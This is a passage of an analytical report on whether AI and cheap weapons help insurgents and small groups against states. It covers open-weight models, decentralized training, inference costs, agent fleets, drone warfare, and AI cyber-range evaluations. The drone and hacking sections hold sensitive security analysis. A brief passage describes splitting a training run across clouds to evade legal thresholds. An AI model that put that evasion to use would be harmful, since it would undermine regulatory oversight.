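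According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, but the debate has continued. In October the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a paper titled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* In November Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

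An American ban could stop Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo and American companies from using Kimi. It could do little to stop Moonshot from publishing models in China or a militia abroad from downloading them. Challengers outside American jurisdiction would keep most of what they have now, but Chinese developers, and ultimately the Chinese government, would have more say over what those challengers get next.

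### Training without a data center

Volunteers could in principle train a model together, without relying on any company to publish one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this decentralized training, where many contributors supply their own computers and nobody is in charge, from the distributed training that large companies already do, where one organization coordinates several distant sites.

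When several sites train a model together, each usually trains a copy on its own share of the data, and the sites then combine their changes. Chips inside a data center do this constantly over very fast connections. Newer algorithms let the copies train separately for longer and can cut the traffic between them by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Machines on several continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, and synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The model did worse than conventional models of similar size, and the largest open-weight models have about a hundred times as many parameters.

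Raw computing power may not be the main obstacle to catching up. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and passed 10¹⁸ operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At Folding@home's peak speed, that would take 67 days, or nearly two years at a tenth of that speed. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different, so a real attempt would probably go worse.

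A home computer also lacks the memory to hold a large model, as standard methods require each participant to do. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, present a method from their company, Spheroid Labs, that splits a model into blocks and lets each participant train just one. On a small text-prediction test, their model's error was 1.36, against about 1.32 for a conventional model. In a simulation of unreliable internet connections, the method worked almost as well as perfect coordination when 86 percent of the updates arrived on time, but quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60 percent did. These are small experiments, a long way from a frontier model, by a company with a product to promote.

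Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training would matter most if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so. They add that the later stages of training, which improve an existing model, are particularly well suited to slow connections. Volunteers are therefore more likely to improve the last good published model than to build a rival to the next one. They would still fall further behind, since large companies can adopt any better method and use it with far more chips.

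A developer could use the same techniques to hide a training run, splitting it among several cloud providers so that each piece stays below the size at which a law applies. The developer would still need enough money for a large run, so this is an option for a state or a company more than for a militia.

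## What does it cost to run AI at scale?

A group that downloads the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro still needs machines that can run such a large model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that the cost of running models was becoming more important relative to the cost of training them, because developers had started to improve performance by using more compute on each answer. If he is right, a free download gives a group less of a model's ability than it used to.

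### Machines to run it on

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in fast memory. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion weights stored at about four bits each, which comes to roughly 1.4 terabytes. K3 has a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each piece of text through only 16 of 896 specialized blocks. This saves a lot of arithmetic but little memory, since the next piece may need any of the other blocks.

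An Nvidia H800 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so K3's weights alone would fill 18 of them. The text being processed also takes up memory, so three servers of eight chips are a more realistic minimum. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the middle of the rental range that Denain and Wu use, 24 chips cost $54 an hour, or about $470,000 a year running continuously. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. A cluster like this can answer many people at once, so the cost is modest for a ministry with thousands of staff but steep for a cell of five.

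Electricity adds little to the bill. The 24 chips and their servers would draw about 31 kilowatts, as much as 25 American homes, which would cost about $27,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A group in hiding may have more trouble getting a steady 31 kilowatts and removing the heat than paying for the electricity.

Hobbyists have run large models on less hardware. Alpha Insights reports that in January 2026 Alex Cheema ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on two linked Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The computers produced 24 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) a second, or about two million a day. Kimi K3, released six months later, would not fit on them.

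An ordinary gaming computer can run a much smaller model. According to Intelligibberish (2026), a technology blog, the 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 needs about 20 gigabytes of memory when compressed to four bits per weight, and produces more than 30 tokens a second on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The smallest Gemma 4 fits in about 1.5 gigabytes, so it can run on a phone.

In 2025 Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag might be longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR currently estimates, the leading models can handle tasks about 3 to 10 times as long as a home computer can. A phone must be further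 behind, because its model has about a thirteenth of the memory.

### What a million tokens costs

Most users rent access to AI models from companies that run them and charge by the token, which Kimi's *Model Pricing* equates with three to four characters of English. A million tokens is about as much text as six long novels. Users pay a higher rate for the text they get back than for the text they send.

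Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026, twice the price of its Opus 4.8, according to Lushbinary's *Building Long-Horizon AI Agents With Claude Fable 5*. A calculation by the programmer Simon Willison implies that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also costs $50 per million output tokens. The Decoder lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches Astra at a fifth of the price, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026).

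| Model | Weights | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | About $10 |

The open-weight model's advantage is that anyone with the hardware can run it privately and several companies can compete to rent it out, though it isn't the cheapest in the table. The Decoder put K3's cost per task at about $0.94, roughly half that of Opus 4.8 and similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model.

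The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the price per token at equal performance had dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve 27 percent of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only to a third, a rate of about fivefold a year.

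*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a 600-fold drop in token prices between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class. These declines are slower than those Epoch AI found, probably because the models companies sell in each class also keep improving, so buyers get better models as well as lower prices.

The best models are still expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that much of the recent progress on advanced tests had depended on more expensive models. Epoch AI adds that small distilled models tend to do better on tests than in practice, and that models below a certain size may not work well as agents. The market seems to be splitting in two. According to Fortune (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities distinguished frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy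 firms can afford, from the "everyday" AI that the rest of the economy uses.

### From training toward use

Ord's longer version of his argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In the chart, the model's score on a difficult mathematics test rises with the compute it spends on the answers. Ord cites research finding that ten times more compute per answer can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training compute. The gains often level off after the compute per answer has increased a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold.

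The chips used to train a model can run many copies of it at once, perhaps millions. If each copy needs 100 times more compute to perform at its best, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many. Someone who steals or downloads the model's weights then saves a smaller share of the total cost of training and running it.

Ord sees an exception for users who care about only a few tasks. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, spending 10,000 times as much brings the price to $100. A small group can afford that for a handful of questions, but a government can't afford it for every form it processes. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might, with 10,000 times the usual compute per answer, perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Using more compute per answer therefore helps a terrorist group with one hard technical problem more than it helps a movement that wants to run a shadow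 administration.

Richer users now get better answers to the same question. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. AI was briefly the same for rich and poor too, until OpenAI introduced a tier that cost ten times as much.

Agents push the cost of use up further. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examines a sample of June 2026 traffic from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The sample's 13 million sessions used 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens, or about 59 calls and 7.3 million tokens per session, far more than any person types or reads. An agent calls the model again after each step, and each call includes much of the earlier text. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, but the volume is so large that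 rereading it can still be the largest part of the bill.

Flat-rate subscriptions hide some of these costs. *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, in The Next Web, reports that OpenAI let people run OpenClaw, a popular free agent program, on $23-a-month subscriptions. Anthropic stopped its subscribers from doing so because the agents used too much compute. A poor challenger gains from such subsidies but can't rely on them.

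Ord also tried to compare agents with human labor in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), dividing the cost of a task by the hours a skilled person would need for it. At their most economical, the agents he studied cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, against $120 for a software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities they cost much more, up to $350 for OpenAI's o3. Those upper figures are probably too high, because a budget large enough to reach a model's limit also has to cover its occasional successes on much longer tasks. Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. The models are old now, but it still matters that every agent's progress flattened as its budget grew, while human progress continued.

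### Price tags for large jobs

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent is an example of what AI costs on an ordinary industrial job. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust code, and the AI bill was about $120,000, according to Jovanović (2026) in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. That is about 15 cents a line, and the total would pay a human engineer at Ord's rate for 1,000 hours, or about six months.

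GitHub's AI-assisted rewrite of its Copilot runtime in Rust took more human work than the token bill suggests, though headlines credited it to one engineer. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a 14.5-week project, with automated tests and human review, that went in through 128 sets of changes. If the lines were spread evenly, reviewers had to check nearly nine sets a week, each more than 6,000 lines long.

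Willison (2026) notes that a similar rewrite, of the programming tool Bun, would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. The rewrite used 690 million output tokens, 5.9 billion new input tokens and 72 billion tokens of text that the model had already processed. At Fable 5's list prices, the output would cost $34,500 and the new input $59,000. That would leave about $71,500, the largest share, for rereading the text already processed.

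At the other extreme, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of roughly 10,000 agents solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years. In 88 hours, they proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. Those tokens would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price. OpenAI used a stronger private model and pays its own costs instead of list prices, but its executives also said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

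The same model had already used nearly 100 agents to solve a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. If those agents cost as much per hour as the Navier–Stokes agents, the run cost around $40,000. Many universities and some armed groups could afford that, but they couldn't have paid for the same run because OpenAI had not put the model on sale.

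### What three budgets buy

The clearest public price for an agent-hour comes from Peter Steinberger, the engineer who created OpenClaw. The Next Web reports that he ran about 100 agents for 30 days and that OpenAI, his employer, covered the $1.3 million bill. He used a faster, more expensive setting, and the normal one would have cost about $300,000. A hundred agents working around the clock for 30 days make 72,000 agent-hours, so an hour cost about $18 at the fast setting and would have cost about $4.17 at the normal one. Unlike Ord's, these hours are clock time and don't measure how much a person would have done in the same period.

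The table applies the lower price to three budgets. The last column shows the results if prices fall fivefold for everyone, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly decline.

| Budget | Agent-hours today | Agents running for 30 days | Agent-hours after a fivefold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2,400 | 3 | 12,000 |
| $1 million | 240,000 | 333 | 1.2 million |
| $1 billion | 240 million | 333,000 | 1.2 billion |

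An actor with $1 billion can buy 100,000 times as many agent-hours as one with $10,000, both before and after the price fall. The smaller actor still gains from the access effect. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours. If the model were on sale at these prices, $10,000 would not cover a project of that size today but would cover two after the price fall. The larger actor could already afford 48,000 such projects.

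Prices don't fall equally for everyone. Kimi charges 40 percent less for large batches of work that can wait, which helps a government searching a year's archive more than a dissident who needs an answer tonight. A company or state that owns its chips also avoids paying someone else's profit margin. Scarcity can hurt even the largest buyers, since there may not be enough chips available to run 333,000 extra agents at short notice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In a shortage, long contracts and privately owned data centers would be worth more than cash.

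### When more agents help

Large fleets of agents help most when a problem is hard and a correct answer is easy to recognize. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent with 100 agents and 63 percent with 10,000. If each agent has a 1 in 10 chance, 100 agents are practically certain to succeed, and the other 9,900 add almost nothing.

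However, attempts by copies of one model are not independent, because the copies tend to share blind spots. METR (2026) compares this to picking apples, where an agent that can reach only the low branches does well at first, but a second agent of the same height finds little left to pick. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1 percent gain in speed took human contributors about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and found that they were more cost-effective than people only at small budgets, up to $3,000 for the best models. The weakest models were not more cost-effective at any budget.

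This evidence comes from six runs on one problem, and it concerns spending more on a single agent rather than coordinating many. The models METR tested are also weaker than today's. OpenAI's mathematicians and engineers seem to have partly remedied shared blind spots by assigning different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, encouraging each group to try its own approach, and passing the most useful ideas between groups. They don't report how 1,000 agents would have done, so the result shows that a huge fleet can solve a very hard problem but leaves open whether a smaller one could have solved it too.

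Some work can't be divided however many agents are available. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, N agents finish it faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that must be done sequentially limits how much extra agents can speed it up. When 5 percent of a job is sequential, 100 agents finish it about 17 times as fast as one, and 10,000 agents only about 20 times as fast. Human checking is often the sequential part. Agents verified the Navier–Stokes proof in another 17 hours using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GitHub had tests but still needed human reviewers. A security service that has agents write reports on a million people must either find staff to read the reports or trust them unread.

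The need for secrecy also limits fleets, and it limits challengers more than states. Steinberger's 100 agents sent 7.6 million requests in a month, a pattern that any provider looking for suspicious customers could notice. A group that avoids providers can use only the hardware it can hide. The Navier–Stokes agents each wrote about 41 tokens a second on average, so the two desktop machines that ran Kimi K2.5 could not have kept up with even one of them. A state can run its fleet in a guarded data center without a provider if it has the chips and the weights.

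Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* predicts that the number of AI analysts an army can have will be proportional to its compute, which favors the rich, but also that private groups with access to cloud computing will gain analytical power that only states used to have. It reports that in a 2025 exercise, American soldiers got AI-assisted strikes approved in under 30 seconds. Once analysis is that quick, another thousand agents add less than another battery of missiles would. That weakens the advantage of having more compute, but it doesn't necessarily help the poorer side, because the rich army can spend its money on missiles instead.

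## Do cheap drones favor insurgents or armies?

An army that can choose targets in seconds still needs weapons to hit them, and drones have made some of those weapons very cheap. Drones are the most direct test so far of the argument that cheap arms help the weak. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its camera feed through goggles and flies it into the target. Other small drones drop a grenade and return for another. The Russian Lancet is a larger, more expensive attack drone.

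Most of these drones contain little AI, because a person steers them by remote control. Their record is mainly evidence about cheap airframes, cameras and radio links, and it may change as software replaces the pilot.

### Easy targets

T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, expected autonomous drones to favor insurgents at first because insurgents have simpler targets (*Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance*, 2016). A group that owns no aircraft can program its drones to hit any aircraft they find, while an army's drones have to distinguish insurgents from civilians. Three ounces of explosive can wreck a parked plane, and a drone that attacks a fuel or ammunition dump needs to carry only the detonator. Insurgents could also threaten an airport in a third country until that country stopped hosting their enemy's planes.

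In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in trucks, had them driven deep into Russia, and used them to attack bombers parked at several airfields. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. The attack supported Hammes's point about parked aircraft, but a state's intelligence service had spent a year and a half preparing it.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps puts more weight on entry costs. In *Democratizing Harm* (2021), she argues that AI is easier to acquire than nuclear weapons because private companies drive its development and some of it is open source. Her best evidence is Islamic State's use of ordinary quadcopters, which it bought for about $650 each. In one month of the battle for Mosul, the group flew 300 quadcopter missions, a third of them armed.

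Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (2015) that if enough drones arrive together, some will get through. Missile batteries run out of missiles, guns point in one direction at a time, and a laser must stay on each target for several seconds. He wanted the United States to have the larger numbers, and his model was 1944, when the Allies built more than 51,000 tanks to Germany's 17,800. By his argument, the advantage goes to whoever has the most drones, which may well be the richer side.

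Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* lists what an analyst would need to know about before deciding between these possibilities: diminishing returns, how reliable autonomy is for a side that depends on open models, uses other than killing, access to parts, and countermeasures.

### How many drones can each side put up?

If extra drones soon stop helping, a rich army's larger fleet matters less. The Georgetown article raises the question of whether 20 autonomous drones in a firefight are at least ten times as useful as one. A RAND Corporation study applied a mathematical model from the First World War to a similar question, according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*. In the model, 950 cheap, simple drones always beat a smaller number of better ones.

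The best-known model of that period is the British engineer Frederick Lanchester's square law. If one side has A drones of quality a and the other has B drones of quality b, they are evenly matched when

aA² = bB²

In one model of drone combat, a larger fleet does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more machines. A side whose drones are only a quarter as good can therefore make up for it with twice as many. If 1,000 drones fight 100 of equal quality, the larger fleet wins and loses only about five. Because adding drones brings increasing returns in this model, cheap drones favor the side that can manufacture more of them.

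The formula assumes that every drone can find an enemy to attack. That is reasonable when two drone fleets meet over a front line, but not when insurgents ambush a convoy. The convoy doesn't know where the insurgents are, so most of the army's extra drones would have nothing to aim at.

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) reports that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million that year. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine expects to build 10 million in 2026, and that Chinese manufacturers expect to build 8 to 15 million. The United States was aiming for 300,000 by 2027, about 3 percent of Ukraine's expected total for 2026.

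Armed groups use drones on a different scale from armies. Lyammouri and Milnes documented 245 drone attacks by armed groups in seven West and Central African countries. In Colombia, The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reported a steep rise from almost nothing, though independent monitors and the defense ministry disagree about the numbers.

| Who | Period | Drone attacks |
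|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups, mostly in the Middle East (Kreps) | Almost all from August 2016 to March 2020 | 440 |
| Colombian armed groups (The Guardian) | 2023 | 0 to 1 |
| Colombian armed groups (The Guardian) | 2025 | 149 to 333 |
| Groups in the Sahel and nearby countries (Lyammouri and Milnes) | September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 |
| Ukraine's armed forces (Ferguson) | May 2026 | About 180,000 targets hit |

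At its May rate, Ukraine hit as many targets in an hour as armed groups in the Sahel attacked in almost three years. Both figures are uncertain because Ukraine counts its own hits and many attacks in the Sahel go unreported, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Instructors, smuggling routes and a year or more of practice are harder for insurgents to get than the money for drones. In March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones against an army camp at Gao airport. Using Ukrainian training data, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the 18 pilots needed about 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones and a support team of 54. First-person-view (FPV) drones cost several hundred dollars each. At $500 each, the attack and practice drones together would cost around $100,000, which a movement of the FLA's size can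 raise. The rocket-propelled grenades that groups attach to the drones are common in the region.

Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones probably limits the damage these groups do more than a lack of skill does. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM carries out the most attacks in the region, but it has shown no new technique for over a year and relies increasingly on drones that drop a bomb and return. A group would need a national industry or a state sponsor to carry out advanced attacks in large numbers.

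Insurgents may be able to ease that limit by improvising. Hammes imagined a workshop with 100 fast 3D printers making 10,000 drones a day. No armed group has come near that, but he told the Institute for National Strategic Studies in 2024 that the speed of adaptation had surprised him. Ukrainian carpenters, for instance, were building wooden drones that could fly 750 kilometers. But the carpenters worked behind the lines of an army that protected them, while insurgents have to hide their workshops from aircraft. The Georgetown article concludes from the history of roadside bombs that determined insurgents could make or import some drones, but nobody has shown that they could make thousands a day.

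### The torpedo boat and its answer

In the late nineteenth century, small, fast boats armed with torpedoes could sink a ship that cost many times as much. The French naval thinkers of the *Jeune École*, or Young School, concluded that these boats would make Britain's great fleet of large ships too vulnerable to use. The Georgetown article describes how navies instead protected their ships with nets, hull bulges that absorbed explosions, and quick-firing guns. The naval powers also copied the challenger's idea by building destroyers, a new kind of small, fast ship, and could afford more of them than the challenger could.

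The same article gives examples of weapons that developed faster than their countermeasures, including advanced ballistic missiles and American missile submarines. The torpedo boat example is therefore a reason to examine defenses against drones, but it can't show how well they will work.

Jamming counters remote-controlled drones by cutting the radio link to the pilot. Pilots in Ukraine responded by controlling drones through a thin optical fiber that trails behind them, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Lyammouri and Milnes date the FLA's first use of fiber to July 2025. In their simulation, a well-equipped base with several kinds of defense stops about 90 percent of ordinary drones but only 51 percent of fiber-guided ones. If ten drones attacked and each faced those odds independently, at least one would get through about 65 percent of the time with ordinary drones and more than 99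 percent of the time with fiber-guided ones. Such a base also keeps only about six interceptors ready.

The cost of interception depends heavily on the method. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while the Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. No country can afford that exchange for long. In 2025, however, Ukrainian firms were selling small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars, so interception can cost less than the Shahed even if it takes several of them. Older weapons may work too. *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (The Dupuy Institute, 2018) recounts a debate that year in which Shmuel Shmuel argued that the computing power that steers a robot can also aim an anti-aircraft gun, whose shells are cheap.

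Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders in the Sahel used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 attacks. At Gao, where Russian troops had a modern air-defense system, it reportedly shot down 12 of the 25 drones, and satellite pictures the next day showed no major damage. The insurgents succeeded elsewhere partly because they faced so little defense. Lyammouri and Milnes's modeling suggests that even poor armies have cheap options, since giving soldiers smoke grenades and training in their use cut expected casualties by 17 to 25 percent.

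### Watching as well as striking

Armies can use unreliable software for surveillance long before they would trust it to fire, because following the wrong motorcycle wastes an hour, while a mistaken strike kills the wrong person. The Georgetown article predicts that this will favor governments. Insurgents already know where the ministry and the barracks are, but the government doesn't know where the insurgents are. The government is also more likely to have the computers to store and analyze thousands of hours of video.

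Mali's army said in a statement carried by aBamako's *Kidal : Trois frappes aériennes contre un point d’intérêt terroriste identifié* (2026) that on November 11, 2026, it followed two men on a motorcycle near Tonka to a meeting place and then bombed the place. It called the men terrorists but did not explain how it had confirmed that.

Surveillance drones also let a government risk fewer soldiers. Insurgents often defeat a stronger foreign army by killing enough of its troops that voters at home want the rest withdrawn. If drones patrol the roads instead of soldiers, the insurgents lose some of that leverage. A ruler could use similar drones against crowds in his own capital.

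The state's drones, however, need pilots, antennas and hangars, which insurgents can attack. An FPV drone costing a few hundred dollars can disable an aircraft costing millions this way. The FLA struck control centers for Mali's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones in September and October 2025. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM seized parts of the northern town of Kidal and briefly held an intact control station. In September, explosive drones hit an army drone base in central Mali, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026).

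### What AI guidance adds

Hammes predicted in 2016 that remote-controlled drones would arrive before autonomous ones, and they did. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that the tens of thousands of drones on Ukraine's front lines were mostly still under remote control and did not work together. AI could make drones autonomous and able to work together, and these two changes would help different people.

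The simpler change is guidance for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a target, and software steers the drone into it even if jamming breaks the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A group with 25 drones could expect about four hits at a 15 percent hit rate and about 19 at 75 percent. An army with a million drones gains by the same factor, but it could already send seven drones at each target. Guidance should also shorten the training that the FLA's pilots needed, so it relieves the shortages that hold small groups back.

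Cooperation between drones would mostly help whoever owns a great many. Scharre argues that no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually, which is why armies have platoons and battalions, whereas software could coordinate 10,000 drones at once and have them attack from several sides. Such coordination is central to Ferguson's argument. He expects models in large data centers to control enormous drone fleets, and a few giants to replace the many small participants as a result, as happened in the internet industry.

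The war Ferguson draws on fits poorly with his forecast that AI favors great powers. Russia has a much larger economy and army than Ukraine, yet by his account it can no longer advance. He attributes this to Russian incompetence and weaker AI. He may be right, but if every great power that loses to a smaller one is judged to have been badly run, very little could count against his forecast.

Insurgents are less certain to get good guidance software than to get drones. Open models for recognizing objects are free, and Ferguson notes that one website hosts thousands of open models and datasets. But the Georgetown article cautions that, because opponents use decoys, smoke and camouflage, combat may require special training data that nobody publishes. Ukraine can train on video from hundreds of thousands of strikes, far more than a group that has carried out a few dozen would have. However, insurgents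 may accept errors that a democratic army would not, and the tanks they target are easier to recognize than fighters in civilian clothes.

There is little evidence of fully autonomous attacks. Kreps discusses a United Nations report on Libya in 2020, where forces allied with the internationally recognized government used a Turkish drone that could pick its own targets. The report did not establish whether the drone ever attacked in that mode.

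### Who has gained so far

Drones have given groups without state backing new abilities. Lawfare counted at least nine African countries where non-state groups had used them. Lyammouri and Milnes found that one group can now copy another's technique in as little as two months. Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026), a Reuters story, traces some of these techniques to Ukraine. It is not always clear which groups have a state sponsor. Mali broke off relations with Ukraine in August 2024 after a Ukrainian intelligence official hinted that his service had helped the Tuareg rebels, though Ukraine's government denied helping them.

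Groups that a state supplies have done better. The Houthi movement in Yemen, with Iranian weapons and parts, has used drones and missiles to disrupt shipping through the Red Sea since late 2023. The United States and its allies sometimes responded with missiles costing millions of dollars. In April 2025, American officials said the Houthis had shot down seven Reaper surveillance drones, together worth more than $200 million, in under six weeks. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis have begun sharing their knowledge with al-Shabaab and the local Islamic State branch in Somalia to help them develop drones.

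In Myanmar, insurgents gained an early lead in drones and then lost it. In late 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used large numbers of small drones to overrun military posts near the Chinese border. The military regime then built up its own drone force with Chinese and Russian equipment, and by October 2025 it had retaken several of the towns it had lost. Conscription, air strikes and Chinese pressure on the ethnic armies also helped the regime, and drones only partly explain either side's gains.

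Weaker states have probably gained the most. Ukraine had almost no navy, yet its explosive drone boats and missiles drove Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. That fits Hammes's forecast that middle powers could achieve with small machines what had once required a great navy. He calculated that one American attack submarine costs as much as 17,500 underwater drones. In Ferguson's account, Iran fought the United States to a stalemate in 2026 that amounted to a strategic victory for Iran. Weak governments have also used drones against rebels. In November 2021, as Tigrayan forces advanced toward Ethiopia's capital, the government attacked them and their supply lines with armed drones bought abroad. The Tigrayans withdrew the following month.

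Among the great powers, China has the clearest advantage, because its factories supply drone parts to nearly everyone. The United States has strong AI but few drones. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre said that the hardest part for an army is working out how to use the technology, and that armies already at war learn this faster. This learning helped Ukraine against Russia, and it now helps both countries relative to armies that have only watched.

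### Denying ground and governing it

In Ukraine, drones have turned a strip about 20 miles wide along the front into an area where Ferguson says people often survive for only minutes. Neither government can run a school or collect a tax there. Drones are very good at making a place ungovernable, which helps insurgents who want to drive the state out, but insurgents who want to govern in its place need more than drones.

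Islamic State flew 300 drone missions a month over Mosul but lost the city in July 2017. The Houthis govern part of Yemen, but they took its capital in 2014 with ground fighters and help from part of the old army, before they had an effective drone force. When JNIM overran provincial capitals in Burkina Faso in 2025, the conflict monitor ACLED attributed the group's effectiveness to squads on motorcycles and other vehicles that overwhelmed the defenders.

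Drones usually strike before such squads attack. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) describes a JNIM ambush in central Mali in September 2026 that began with drone strikes and continued with an assault on foot, killing at least four Russians. In the simulation by Lyammouri and Milnes, giving soldiers portable anti-drone equipment raised the share of drones stopped in a combined assault from 10 to 29 percent, but casualties barely fell because the fighters on the ground finished the attack. The FLA's footage of the Kidal operation shows only four drone runs.

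A group can also bring down a government just by cutting off its fuel, food and revenue for long enough, as JNIM has tried to do in Mali. But whoever took over in Bamako would then need police, judges and clerks to govern. The Malian army has a similar problem. It can track a motorcycle across the desert and destroy it with a drone, but that doesn't give the villages along the road a teacher, a court or a reason to prefer the government.

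## Does AI help small groups in cyberattacks, weapons-making and dissent?

A group with money and a smuggler can get drones, but hacking, biological weapons and political organizing depend more on expertise than on equipment, and small groups have usually had too few experts. An AI model that supplied the expertise for a few hundred dollars could change these fields more than it changes drone warfare. The evidence that AI already does this is strong for hacking, weak for biology and mostly anecdotal for dissent.

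### Attacks without hackers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measured how far open models lag in hacking, tests whether models can attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, on their own. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network with a planted way in. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. AISI has since built Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Security experts reviewed its design, and it has no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through it in every run they completed.

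| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

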